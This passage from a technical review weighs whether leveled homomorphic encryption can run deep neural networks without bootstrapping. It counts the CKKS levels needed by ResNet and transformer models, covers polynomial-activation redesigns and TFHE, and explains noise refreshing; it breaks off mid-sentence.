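ResNet-20, a common test case in this field, classifies small images and is tiny by current standards, with about 270,000 weights. It has 19 convolutions, which are linear layers that apply the same small grid of weights at every position of an image. A ReLU follows each convolution, and the network ends with another linear layer. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2025), a system that converts ordinary networks into encrypted ones, evaluates any convolution in a single level.

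With 14 levels for each ReLU, the total is

19 × 1 + 19 × 14 + 1 = 286 levels

of which the ReLUs use 266. Even at the theoretical minimum of 11 levels per ReLU, the network would need 229. The largest degree in the security tables provides between 68 and 90.

The behaviour of real systems is consistent with deep networks needing hundreds of levels. Orion leaves ten levels after each noise refresh, and it places 37 refreshes in ResNet-20. It places 351 in ResNet-50, a deeper network for larger images, but many of these refresh different ciphertexts at the same depth, so the count overstates how much deeper ResNet-50 is.

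Most of the 266 levels come from approximating ReLU accurately. A designer can avoid them by replacing ReLU with a low-degree polynomial and training the network to work with it. The critics' case is therefore stronger if a network runs out of levels even with low-degree activations.

### A ResNet-20 that ran out of levels

Khattab and Bouzar-Benlabiod (2026), in *Pure Leveled CKKS for CNN Inference*, tested this by trying to run ResNet-20 without any refresh. They used integer quantization and decomposed the convolutions to fit more of the network within the depth limit.

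Quantization can avoid rescaling, which uses up a level to remove the extra scaling factor from a product. If the designer rounds the weights to small whole numbers, the server can multiply by them with a scaling factor of 1. The scale of the ciphertext then stays the same, so the server can skip the rescaling.

But the encrypted values still grow with the size of the weights and the number of terms in each sum. Suppose the weights go up to 15 and each output sums 144 products, as in a convolution with a 3 × 3 grid over 16 input channels. Values can then grow by about 11 bits per layer. CKKS software stores a ciphertext as remainders, called limbs, modulo a list of primes that each fit into one machine word. Each rescaling drops one prime from the list. Five layers of growth (55 bits) fit in a 60-bit limb but a sixth does not, so the server still has to rescale and lose a prime. The actual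 room for growth is less than 60 bits, since the values take up part of the limb from the start.

The accumulated size of the values cannot exceed the width of a limb, so quantization delays rescaling but does not eliminate it. Khattab and Bouzar-Benlabiod call this the finite limb depth bound. Quantization also helps only with multiplications by known weights. When the server squares an encrypted value inside an activation, it multiplies two scaling factors together, and rounding the weights does not prevent this.

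Combining several rescalings into one does not avoid the bound either. Akherati and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Input Ciphertext Multiplication for Homomorphic Encryption*, designed hardware that multiplies three or more ciphertexts in one operation. This is faster than multiplying them in pairs, but a product of three ciphertexts still drops two primes to keep the noise at a similar level.

The decomposition was meant to reduce the number of multiplications between ciphertexts and weights, but it increased them by 30.7%. Singular value decomposition rewrites a 3 × 3 grid of weights as a sum of simpler grids, each the product of one column and one row. Each simpler grid needs 3 + 3 = 6 multiplications instead of 9, so the method saves work only if it uses fewer than 1.5 simpler grids on average. It needed an average of 1.9 to keep 95% of the "energy" of the original weights, a measure of how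 much of them the approximation preserves.

A small network, TinyConvNet, ran correctly with a maximum error of 0.000225, which confirmed that the program worked. ResNet-20 did not finish. Its layers come in nine blocks, and each block has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The server can only add two ciphertexts at the same level, so it has to bring the shortcut down to the level of the block's output. Khattab and Bouzar-Benlabiod found that the gap between the two followed an exact formula:

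levels used at shortcut k = 3 + 7k

The run used a chain of 60 primes at ring degree 65,536. The formula gives 59 levels at k = 8, and the chain ran out there, as predicted, after 169,741 rotations and 555.7 seconds. The network has nine shortcuts, so the run failed either at the end or one block before it.

Two convolutions take at least two of the seven levels in each block. That leaves at most five for two activations, so the network must have replaced an accurate ReLU with activations that use few levels. The modulus chain was also longer than 128-bit security permits, unless its primes averaged about 29 bits or less. Sixty primes of 38 bits would make a modulus of 2,280 bits, and Bossuat and colleagues allow 1,747 at this ring degree. With the 32 levels that the three-piece setting provides, the formula predicts failure at the fifth shortcut.

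By the same formula, nine shortcuts need 66 levels, and ring degree 131,072 provides 68 with three pieces. If the formula continues to hold, doubling the ring degree to that size would be just enough to run the whole network. Khattab and Bouzar-Benlabiod limit their conclusion to "the tested parameter regime" and recommend refreshing less often rather than never.

### Counting a transformer block

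Each transformer block in a language model contains three operations that are hard to compute under encryption: softmax, an activation function, and normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by its typical size. Normalisation gets less attention than the other two but uses the most depth, because it requires a square root and a division.

*ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the levels that each step uses in an encrypted LLaMA-type model, which follows Meta's widely copied language model design.

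| Step in one block | Levels |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before attention | 19 |
| Position encoding, attention scores and scaling | 3 |
| Sigmoid, in place of softmax | 5 |
| Weighted sum of the values | 1 |
| Second normalisation | 19 |
| SiLU activation | 6 |
| Product of the activation with a second branch | 1 |
| Third normalisation | 19 |
| Total | 73 |

Each normalisation uses 19 levels. ENSI refreshes the noise right after the square root, when nine levels have been used and ten remain. A scheme without refreshing has to supply all 19.

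A model with 32 blocks, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, would need 32 × 73 = 2,336 levels, about 26 times the 90 levels that ring degree 131,072 provides at most.

The count already reflects several simplifications. He and colleagues use a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so multiplying by the weights takes only additions and subtractions and uses no levels. They replace softmax with a sigmoid, a simpler S-shaped function applied to each score separately, which avoids softmax's division. These changes may have reduced accuracy somewhat. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model got 71.65% of the questions right without encryption and 65.89% with it. On two other tests it lost between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

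The count could be reduced in other places. The third normalisation is specific to this model, and an ordinary LLaMA block has two, which gives 54 levels per block. Using polynomials of degree 50 instead of 60 reduces each normalisation to 17 levels, but raises the average error from 0.000004 to 0.00004. These reductions would not be enough, because even if normalisation used no levels, each block would still use 16 and the 32 blocks would use 512.

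ENSI's security settings seem doubtful. They provide 48 levels at a default ring degree of 2¹⁴, where the ciphertext modulus is limited to 430 bits, or less than nine bits per level. It is hard to see how they could reach the 128-bit security that He and colleagues state. This affects their running times, but a polynomial uses the same number of levels at any ring degree.

Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, stayed within the depth limit by having the client do part of the computation. Their model, DNAGPT, reads DNA sequences and has 12 transformer blocks. The server computed only the linear layers and the products between encrypted values. For every softmax, activation and inverse square root, the client decrypted the numbers, calculated the exact result and sent back a fresh encryption. The client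 also re-encrypted the full state between blocks. Thirteen levels were then enough for a model with any number of blocks, and the final label matched the one from the unencrypted model. But each block required 857 separate decryptions or encryptions by the client, and the client saw so many intermediate results that a determined one could have reconstructed the weights, so the method is unsuitable for a developer who wants to keep a model secret from its users.

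### Choosing larger parameters

The obvious reply to all these counts is that the client can choose larger parameters, and it is correct. For any network with a known number of layers, some parameter set is large enough, so the critics cannot prove that the depth limit rules out deep networks. They can prove only that a given parameter set supports a fixed number of levels, and that k levels cannot bring the error of a ReLU below about 0.14/2^k. Since the modulus and the ring degree both grow in proportion to the depth, a CKKS ciphertext grows with the square of the depth. This is a practical burden, but it is much slower than the exponential growth that would make large depths hopeless in principle.

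Whether the depth limit rules out deep networks is thus a judgement about how much computing resource is acceptable. The table gives estimated sizes for the networks above, again with a 40-bit base and 38-bit slices, and with five pieces for key switching. The security tables of Bossuat and colleagues end at ring degree 131,072, so the estimates for larger degrees assume that the permitted modulus keeps growing in proportion to the degree.

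| Network | Levels | Ring degree | One fresh ciphertext | One evaluation key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cheap activations | 66 | 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 84 MB | 505 MB |
| One ENSI block | 73 | 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 92 MB | 555 MB |
| ResNet-20, accurate ReLU | 286 | 524,288 (2¹⁹) | 1.4 GB | 8.6 GB |
| 32 ENSI blocks | 2,336 | 4,194,304 (2²²) | 93 GB | 559 GB |

The server needs a separate key for each rotation distance it uses. Galanopoulos and colleagues used 80 rotation keys. At the size in the last row, 80 keys would take 45 terabytes. By comparison, Kanpak and Unat's system refreshes the noise and stays at ring degree 65,536, and all its evaluation keys take 49.63 GiB and fit on one graphics processor.

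Keys can take up a lot of memory even with much smaller parameters. Galanopoulos and colleagues also built a version of DNAGPT that needed no help from the client. One block ran, but when they set up the program to run several blocks in sequence with refreshes in between, the keys and other fixed data exceeded 80 GB of processor memory before the calculation began. They attribute this to their software, parameters and data layout, and note that another system, THOR, has run a full transformer without the client's help.

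The sizes in the last row look somewhat less extreme per encrypted number. A ciphertext at ring degree 4,194,304 holds about 2.1 million numbers, so each takes up 44 kilobytes, compared with 1.3 kilobytes for the small ResNet-20. Storage per number grows only in proportion to the depth. Ciphertexts also shrink as the server uses up levels, to about half their original size on average. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as 4,096 numbers at every layer, so one ciphertext could hold a 512-token prompt. But when the model writes its answer one token at a time, each new token would occupy one 512th of a 93 GB ciphertext, and the server would have to process the whole ciphertext.

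*SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), a review by Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues, concludes that running times and memory currently restrict encrypted inference to "severely reduced models and datasets". This conclusion also covers systems that use bootstrapping, so it is stronger evidence that encrypted deep learning takes a lot of time and memory in general than that the depth limit is the cause.

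On current hardware, the critics' conclusion is hard to dispute for a 32-block language model. It is less clear for ResNet-20, where the memory needed depends on the activation function. With activations that use little multiplicative depth, 80 evaluation keys would need about 40 GB, which fits on a single large graphics processor. With an accurate ReLU, 80 keys would need nearly 700 GB.

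## The case that networks can be redesigned to fit the limit

ResNet-20 needs 286 levels with an accurate ReLU, but only 66 in the version that Khattab and Bouzar-Benlabiod tried to run. Both versions have the same number of layers. They differ in the activation function and in how the program carries out each layer, both of which the designer can change. Chielle, Alam and colleagues (2025) therefore describe depth as "not an immutable property of the model architecture" in *Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Neural Networks using Low-Degree Polynomial Approximations and Structural Optimizations*. They reduced ResNet-20 to 39 sequential multiplications and ran it from start to finish without bootstrapping.

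### Squares instead of ReLU

The idea goes back to CryptoNets, a network that a team at Microsoft Research built in 2016 to read encrypted images of handwritten digits. The team replaced ReLU with x², which takes one multiplication and needs no approximation. CryptoNets had only two of these activations, so about five multiplications in sequence were enough. It got about 99% of the digits right. A run took 250 seconds whether the client sent one image or 4,096, because each ciphertext could hold the same pixel from 4,096 images.

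Google's encrypted fraud detector, which also runs without bootstrapping, is about as deep.

Quadratic activations also cut the introduction's ten-layer example from about 40 levels to 20, the most that ring degree 32,768 provides at 38 bits per level. But for years nobody could train deep networks with them.

### Why deep polynomial networks blow up

ReLU leaves a positive number as it is, while a quadratic makes large numbers much larger. The quadratic that best fits ReLU between −2 and 2, in the least-squares sense, is about 0.19 + 0.5x + 0.23x². At x = 2 it gives 2.1, which is close enough to ReLU's 2, but at x = 10 it gives 28.6, where ReLU gives 10. The table shows the result of passing a value of 10 through several activations in a row, assuming that the linear layers in between leave it unchanged.

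| Activations passed | With ReLU | With the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 10 | 207 |
| 3 | 10 | 10,100 |
| 4 | 10 | 24 million |

In training, a few such values are enough to make the weights explode. Karthik Garimella, Nandan Kumar Jha and Brandon Reagen named this problem "escaping activations" in 2021. According to Chielle and colleagues, it kept low-degree activations out of networks deeper than AlexNet (eight layers) and VGG-11 (eleven layers). Garimella and Reagen later co-wrote Orion, which relies on bootstrapping.

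Chielle and colleagues keep the values in range with three changes to training:

- They add a penalty to the training loss whenever the input to an activation falls outside −2 to 2.
- They clip such inputs to the range before applying the polynomial, so that a single bad value can't ruin a training step. The penalty still sees the unclipped value.
- They start the penalty at a hundredth of its full strength and raise it over four passes through the data, because at first many values are out of range and the full penalty would swamp everything else.

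The strength of the penalty matters most. At the chosen strength, ResNet-18 correctly classified 93.7% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. When the penalty was a hundred or more times weaker, accuracy fell to between 11 and 15%, hardly better than guessing. The width of the range matters less, and widening it to −10 to 10 lowered accuracy by about two points.

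Clipping happens only in training because it needs a comparison, which encrypted arithmetic can't perform. When the network is in use, only its training keeps values within the range. They will probably stay there on photographs like the ones it trained on, but an auditor often sends deliberately strange inputs, which could push values out of range and produce a meaningless answer that decrypts normally.

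### How ResNet-18 went from 87 levels to 18

The starting point for the level count is PILLAR, an earlier method that trains deep networks with a polynomial of degree 4. Each PILLAR activation uses three levels, two to reach the fourth power and one to multiply by the coefficients. ResNet-18 has 17 convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation (which shifts and rescales the values) and an activation, then an average and a final linear layer. If everything except an activation uses one level, the total is

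17 + 17 + 17 × 3 + 1 + 1 = 87 levels

Replacing the polynomial with a quadratic saves one level per activation and leaves 70. The remaining steps rearrange the calculation without changing its result.

**Node fusing.** After training, batch normalisation multiplies by a fixed number and adds another. The server can merge both numbers into the neighbouring layer. For example, if the normalisation is 2x + 1 and the activation is x² + x, the server computes (2x + 1)² + (2x + 1) = 4x² + 6x + 2. In the same way, it can merge the sum at the end of a residual shortcut into the activation that follows, which becomes a quadratic in two variables. Node fusing removes 17 levels and leaves 53.

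Weight redistribution saves a level by moving a multiplication into the next layer's weights. A quadratic such as 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.1 takes two levels, because the server has to square x and then multiply by 0.25. Dividing the whole polynomial by 0.25 gives x² + 2x + 0.4, which takes one level but is four times too large, so the designer multiplies the weights of the next convolution by 0.25. Similarly, the server can compute an average by adding up the numbers and leaving the division to the next layer's weights. In a network with shortcuts, every branch that meets at a sum needs the same correction.

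Together, these steps bring ResNet-18 down to 35 levels: 17 convolutions, 17 squarings and the final layer. Redistribution alone gives the same count, because a normalisation whose multiplier is 1 uses no level. Fusing therefore only reduces the number of operations.

CKKS normally drops one prime from the modulus after each multiplication, and that prime has to be close to the scaling factor. In tower reuse, Chielle and colleagues instead use primes close to the square of the scaling factor, so the server can perform a squaring and the following convolution before dropping one prime for both. This brings ResNet-18 to 18 levels.

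| Network | Degree-4 activation | Quadratic | + fusing | + redistribution | + tower reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87 | 70 | 53 | 35 | 18 |
| ResNet-20 | 97 | 78 | 59 | 39 | 20 |
| ResNet-32 | 157 | 126 | 95 | 63 | 32 |

The last column is easy to misread because tower reuse halves the number of primes but doubles the length of each, so it uses about as much of the modulus as before. ResNet-20 still performs 39 multiplications in sequence. They fit into ring degree 32,768 because each uses only 21 bits of the modulus, instead of the 38 in the sample setting of Bossuat and colleagues. At 38 bits each, they would need about 1,500 bits and therefore ring degree 65,536.

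Tower reuse makes such a short scaling factor possible. For fast polynomial arithmetic, each prime has to be one more than a multiple of 65,536, which is twice the ring degree. Only 61 such numbers lie below four million, and most of them aren't prime. That leaves fewer than the 39 different primes of about 21 bits that the server would need, but there are plenty of 42 bits.

Shorter scaling factors reduce precision. A 38-bit factor gives results accurate to about 22 binary digits, so a 21-bit factor probably leaves about five. That seems to be enough to choose between ten classes. Chielle and colleagues picked the shortest factors that preserved accuracy, and the deeper ResNet-32 needed 26 bits.

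These networks have thin but mostly sound security margins. ResNet-32 uses 1,745 bits at ring degree 65,536, where the current limit is 1,747. ResNet-18 exceeds the limit of 868 at ring degree 32,768 by one bit. ResNet-20 exceeds it by 38 bits, and Chielle and colleagues estimate its security at 124.4 bits instead of 128. Reaching the full 128 would require either shortening the scaling factor by a bit, which could reduce accuracy, or doubling the ring degree.

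### Accuracy and speed

A ciphertext at ring degree 32,768 can hold 16,384 numbers, and one colour channel of a CIFAR image fills only 1,024 of them. Other systems pack several channels into a ciphertext to save time. Chielle and colleagues give each channel its own ciphertext and use part of the empty space for a second, separately trained network. The server runs both networks at once with the same operations, and averaging their scores improves accuracy.

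This layout is slow because the server has to encode every weight in the form its layer requires. To reduce the work, Chielle and colleagues group similar weights and replace each group with one shared value. They group the weights in each column of the convolution's grid separately, because weights can share an encoding only within the same layer and column. With 64 shared values per column, ResNet-20 took 314 seconds instead of 1,886, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.06% to 94.01%. Two networks together need more shared values, because each value has to suit a pair of weights, and this makes the more accurate settings slower.

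The table gives the fastest and the most accurate encrypted settings from the main results. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes.

| Data set | Network | Unencrypted ReLU, one / two networks | Encrypted, one network | Encrypted, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.57% / 95.29% | 93.62% in 504 s | 94.73% in 1,164 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 94.84% / 95.57% | 94.01% in 314 s | 95.08% in 611 s |
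| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 95.23% / 95.59% | 93.75% in 1,833 s | 94.76% in 3,093 s |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.22% / 78.20% | 74.31% in 520 s | 76.82% in 1,202 s |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 74.96% / 77.80% | 73.68% in 323 s | 77.16% in 690 s |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 76.58% / 78.43% | 73.49% in 1,803 s | 77.24% in 3,797 s |

None of these runs uses bootstrapping. The version that Chielle and colleagues published for a security conference in November 2026 also lists zero bootstrapping operations for all 32 encrypted runs in its main results. They plan to use bootstrapping only for deeper networks, and they project that a single operation would extend ResNet-32 to about fifty layers.

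They also say that their method closes the accuracy gap to ReLU, but this compares two polynomial networks with one ReLU network. One polynomial network is about one to three points less accurate than one ReLU network, and two are 0.5 to 1.4 points less accurate than two ReLU networks. These losses are small, but ResNet-32 lost 4.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, even before weight grouping.

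Comparisons with other encrypted systems also need care. The original ResNet paper reported 91.25% accuracy for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while Chielle and colleagues get 94.84% with ReLU, so their network is presumably wider or better trained than the one rival systems encrypt. Their system runs ResNet-20 up to about four times faster than those systems, but the advantage nearly disappears on ResNet-32 with CIFAR-10.

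The slowdown from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32 supports the critics. ResNet-32 has 1.6 times as many multiplications in sequence but takes almost six times as long, mainly because it needs twice the ring degree. Memory use rises from 170–280 GB to around a terabyte, partly because these settings limit the auxiliary modulus to one prime to free bits for levels. As a result, ResNet-32 needs 33 pieces for key switching, and each evaluation key is more than 900 MB.

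Each layer of ResNet-32, a convolution plus an activation, uses 52 bits of the modulus. At ring degree 131,072, the largest in the security tables, the modulus would have room for about 66 such layers if the scaling factor didn't have to grow again. Leveled encryption can therefore run image classifiers of a depth that was common in 2016, given enough memory.

### Auditing a retrained network

Fusing, redistribution and tower reuse do not change the network's function, so an auditor has no reason to worry about them. But the quadratic activations do matter, because the owner has to train the network with them, which produces a new model with its own weights.

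A redesigned network that matches the original's accuracy may still behave differently. Chielle and colleagues trained each of their networks ten times from different random starting points and noticed that the copies could classify the same image differently, especially when it was near the boundary between two classes. Those copies shared an architecture and an activation function. A ReLU network and its polynomial replacement have less in common, so an auditor looking for rare failures in the replacement could find some that the deployed model doesn't have and miss some that it does.

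The owner could avoid the problem by deploying the polynomial network to everyone, since it also runs unencrypted on ordinary hardware. The audited model would then be the deployed one. An image classifier loses one or two percentage points of accuracy this way. A leading language model would have to be retrained with an untried activation function at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and no owner is likely to do that for an audit.

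In this design only the input is secret. The server works with unencrypted weights, which suits an owner who runs its own model on an evaluator's encrypted questions, but not an owner who wants someone else to run the model.

### Transformers without division

Each normalisation in He and colleagues' LLaMA-type model used 19 levels. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) explains why convolutional networks don't have this problem. Their batch normalisation divides by an average spread recorded during training, which is then a constant. Layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers, measures the spread of each new input, so the divisor is itself encrypted. The remedy is to train a transformer-style network that groups its values as layer normalisation does but divides by recorded constants. Normalisation at inference is then a multiplication by known numbers plus an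 addition, and the server can fuse it with the next layer.

The same trick works for attention, with a recorded constant replacing the divisor that softmax would compute. Unlike ordinary layer normalisation, however, a recorded constant can't pull an unusually large input back to the normal range, so the input is still unusually large when it reaches the next polynomial.

Xie, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ULD-Net*, trained whole transformers in which every operator, including a normalisation called PolyNorm, is a polynomial with a multiplicative depth of at most 3. Their choice of which values to normalise together keeps those values in a manageable range through many layers. They also replaced standard attention with linear attention, which leaves out softmax.

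Xie and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and full-size photographs and is far harder than CIFAR. ViT-Small, a transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches, classified 76.70% of the images correctly on its first guess, and the larger ViT-Base classified 75.20% correctly. Xie and colleagues call these results comparable to those of the original models. They are strong evidence that low-degree polynomials can work on more than toy images, although the larger network was less accurate than the smaller one.

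Even a depth of 3 per operator accumulates across a network, and both networks have 12 blocks in their standard form. The table estimates the levels in one block, first with every operator at its lowest plausible depth and then with every non-linear operator at the maximum of 3.

| Step in one block | Cheapest | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Two normalisations | 0 (fused) | 6 |
| Projections into attention | 1 | 1 |
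| Products in linear attention | 2 | 3 |
| Projection out of attention | 1 | 1 |
| Two linear layers after attention | 2 | 2 |
| Activation between them | 1 | 3 |
| Total per block | 7 | 16 |
| Total for 12 blocks | 84 | 192 |

At 38 bits per level, ring degree 131,072 provides between 68 and 90 levels, so the version of the network that uses the fewest levels might just fit. At the 26 bits per level that ResNet-32 needed, it would provide about 130. The version that uses the most levels doesn't fit in either case and would need a ring degree of at least 262,144, which the security tables don't cover. Whether a leveled scheme can run this network therefore depends on details that "depth at most 3" doesn't specify.

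By the same arithmetic, a language model with 32 blocks would need between 224 and 512 levels. That is far fewer than the 2,336 levels of the LLaMA-type model, but still several times the budget. Xie and colleagues trained image classifiers, and training a language model with such activations may be harder.

Other results with transformers are weaker than they first look. In *Kernel-Based ReLU Approximation for Homomorphic Encryption-Compatible Privacy-preserving Deep Learning Models* (2026), a vision transformer with a fitted quadratic activation reached only 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Plain squaring did better, and higher-degree polynomials were no more accurate, so the activation probably wasn't what limited accuracy. Small transformers without pretraining usually do badly on datasets this small.

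*AutoPoly-HE* (2026) reports encrypted inference for three sizes of vision transformer, but the transformer itself runs on the unencrypted image. Only its output, a single vector summarizing the image, is encrypted for the final classification step. The encrypted computation has little depth because it excludes nearly all of the network, and the image stays private only if the client runs the transformer.

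Designers can also adapt a network to encryption without changing its depth. In *Towards Zero Rotation and Beyond*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed an image classifier to spend less computation on rotations. At similar accuracy, it was about ten times as fast as earlier designs on ImageNet and six times as fast on Tiny ImageNet. They use homomorphic encryption only for the linear computations, so they don't have to deal with the depth of the non-linear ones. Their result still supports the broader point that networks designed for ordinary processors do much unnecessary computation under encryption.

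### Exact ReLU on encrypted bits

The designs described so far give up ReLU to save depth. SHE, a 2019 network by Qian Lou and Lei Jiang, keeps ReLU by encrypting each bit of every number separately. It uses TFHE, a scheme descended from GSW and better known for its bootstrapping, in a leveled mode that does not bootstrap.

ReLU is easy to compute when each bit of a number is encrypted separately. The first bit gives the sign, and the server ANDs the opposite of that bit with each of the other bits. This sets the other bits to 0 if the number is negative and leaves them unchanged otherwise. It takes one level and no approximation, so the designer can use standard ReLU without the risk of activations leaving the range where an approximation is accurate.

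Weighted sums become harder than the ReLU, the reverse of CKKS. Lou and Jiang rounded the weights to powers of two, so that a multiplication only shifts the bits and uses no levels. The server still has to add the shifted numbers, and the carries use levels. A textbook circuit adds 144 numbers, as in a typical ResNet-20 convolution, by repeatedly replacing three numbers with two that have the same sum. That takes 12 rounds with at least one level each, plus about five levels to add the last two numbers. With the ReLU, a layer uses about 18 levels, more than the 15 or so that CKKS needs for a convolution and an accurate polynomial ReLU.

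Slow noise growth could make up for this, as in the GSW chains that multiply a running result by fresh bits. TFHE multiplies a large GSW ciphertext by a smaller, simpler one, which gives another of the smaller kind with only a fixed amount of noise added. But the sign bit that controls a ReLU is computed, so it comes out in the smaller form. The server has to convert it to GSW form to use it as a control, and TFHE normally does this by bootstrapping. Keeping every bit in GSW form avoids the conversion, but then the noise multiplies at each level again. By the worst-case bound, ring degree 131,072 allows about 120 levels of gates, or six layers of this kind. Shorter numbers and average-case noise would allow somewhat more.

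Lou and Jiang reported that SHE cut running times by 76 to 94% compared with earlier leveled networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Most later work has moved away from SHE's approach. Chielle and colleagues reject TFHE for neural networks because expressing each operation as a sequence of binary gates takes too much computation.

The approach works better when the model's owner encrypts the weights than when the owner leaves them readable. With encrypted weights, each layer would bring in freshly encrypted bits, and multiplying by them would add to the existing noise instead of multiplying it. The system would still have to convert the sign bits at every ReLU.

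## The case for refreshing the noise

Chielle and colleagues avoid bootstrapping as far as ResNet-32 but plan to use it for deeper networks. Advocates of bootstrapping go further and regard the depth limit as self-imposed, since a calculation runs out of levels only if its designer chooses never to refresh. If the server refreshes each ciphertext when its levels run out, the same parameters work for a network of any depth. Each extra layer then adds a fixed amount of work, whereas in a leveled scheme it makes every ciphertext and key larger.

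### Decrypting under encryption

Decryption is a calculation with two inputs, the ciphertext and the secret key. The server already has the ciphertext. If the client also sends an encrypted copy of the key, the server can run the decryption homomorphically, and the result is a new ciphertext of the same message.

In a small learning-with-errors example modulo 16, the secret key is (1, 0, 1). To encrypt a bit, the client picks three random numbers, say 5, 11 and 9, multiplies each by its key bit and adds the products, which gives 14. It then adds a small error, plus 8 if the bit is 1. For a 1 with an error of 1, the total is 14 + 8 + 1 = 23, or 7 modulo 16, so the ciphertext is (5, 11, 9, 7). To decrypt, the client subtracts 14 from 7, which gives 9 modulo 16. Since 9 is closer to 8 than to 0 or 16, the bit is 1.

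The server has 5, 11, 9 and 7 unencrypted, but it has the three key bits only in encrypted form. It multiplies each encrypted key bit by the matching number, subtracts the products from 7 and rounds, all under encryption. The rounding removes the old error of 1, just as it does when the client decrypts. The new ciphertext contains noise only from the server's steps, which are the same every time. A ciphertext that was close to failing therefore comes out no noisier than one that was nearly fresh.

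Bootstrapping works only if the scheme supports the depth of its own decryption plus at least one more multiplication. A fully homomorphic scheme is thus a leveled scheme with enough levels for that calculation, which the server repeats as often as necessary. The client also has to assume that it is safe to publish its key encrypted under itself.

### Refreshing with GSW chains

The subtraction wraps around at the modulus and the rounding is a comparison, so doing either bit by bit takes many gates in sequence. In 2014, Jacob Alperin-Sheriff and Chris Peikert avoided this with chains of GSW multiplications. As certFHE Community KB's *GSW* explains, they represented the running total as a position instead of a binary number, so adding a number means moving that many places. At the end, the server checks whether the final position matches each total that rounds to 1, and adds up the results.

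Ring versions make the moves cheap. Under the rule xⁿ = −1, multiplying a polynomial by x⁵ shifts its coefficients five places, with a change of sign for those that wrap around. To process the first number of the example, the server computes

new = old + s₁ × (x⁵ × old − old)

where s₁ is the first key bit, encrypted in GSW form. The polynomial moves five places if s₁ is 1 and stays where it is if s₁ is 0, and the server can't tell which has happened. The server fills the starting polynomial with the right answer for each possible total. After the last key bit, the answer for the actual total is in first place, and the server extracts it.

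Each step of the refresh multiplies the running result by a fresh encryption of a single bit, so the GSW noise grows by addition. A typical key has around 600 bits, so the final noise is about 600 times that of one step, which takes only about nine more bits of modulus. If each step multiplied the noise instead, no practical modulus would be large enough. Because the noise grows slowly, TFHE can use numbers that fit in one machine word and a ring degree of one or two thousand, which make the refresh fast.

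### Refreshing a CKKS ciphertext

CKKS needs a different procedure because one ciphertext holds thousands of numbers. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) divides it into four steps. In the first step, the server takes the numbers that make up an exhausted ciphertext, which has only a small modulus q₀ left, and treats them as if they belonged to a much larger modulus Q. This makes room for more multiplications, but decryption no longer discards multiples of q₀, so the ciphertext now encrypts m + q₀I, where m is the message and I is an unknown whole number.

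The other steps remove q₀I. The unwanted multiples are in the coefficients of the underlying polynomial, whereas the server can apply a function only to the slots, which hold a transformed version of the coefficients. The second step moves the coefficients into slots, the third removes the multiples and the fourth moves the results back. Some systems do the last step first. Both moves are multiplications by known matrices. Removing the multiples is harder, since no polynomial does it exactly, and most systems use a sine wave, which repeats at regular intervals and is nearly straight around zero:

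m ≈ (q₀/2π) × sin(2π(m + q₀I)/q₀)

If q₀ is 1,000, m is 10 and I is 3, the server holds an encryption of 3,010 and the formula gives 9.993. The result is accurate when m is much smaller than q₀, and an arcsine can correct most of the remaining error.

Approximating the sine takes a high-degree polynomial, so the refresh itself uses up levels. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses ring degree 65,536 for an encrypted language model. Its refresh restores 28 levels and uses 15 of them: four to move the coefficients into slots, eight to remove the multiples and three to move the coefficients back. This leaves 13 for the network.

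This overhead sets a minimum size for the parameters. Ring degree 32,768 provides 15 levels with three-piece key switching, so a refresh like Cachemir's would use up all the levels it restored. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026) fits a refresh into that ring degree, but keeps only one usable level and about seven bits of precision. At ring degree 131,072, the paper's refresh keeps 23 levels and 28.5 bits.

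Unlike a TFHE refresh, a CKKS refresh can't remove old errors, because they are part of the approximate message, as *ReBoot* (2025) points out. It restores levels but adds a little error of its own, so a deep network gradually loses precision. The loss seems manageable. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a prompt through Llama-3-8B with refreshes gave a relative error of 0.035% in the final hidden values.

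The main advantage of CKKS is that it refreshes many values at once. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues timed both kinds of refresh on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics processor.

| Size of each value | TFHE, one value | CKKS, full ciphertext | CKKS, per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2.16 ms | 5.24 ms for 16,384 values | 0.3 microseconds |
| 6 bits | 15.7 ms | 31.4 ms for 32,768 values | 1 microsecond |

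The comparison is a little unfair to TFHE, because software can also refresh TFHE values in batches. But the best batched rate that Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite for this processor is about 40,000 bits a second, while their CKKS refresh handles 3.1 million. TFHE is still faster for a single value on the B200, a data-centre processor, but a neural network layer has thousands of values, so most encrypted networks use CKKS.

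### Applying the activation during the refresh

A TFHE refresh ends by selecting one entry from a table the server filled in beforehand. Léo Ducas and Daniele Micciancio noticed in 2015 that the table can contain the results of a Boolean function, so the server applies the function during the refresh. The designers of TFHE extended this to larger numbers a year later. Cryptographers call this technique functional, or programmable, bootstrapping.

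In CKKS, the sine can serve the same purpose. Yang and colleagues built ReLU out of it in RBOOT, using an identity that *Felid* (2026) reproduces:

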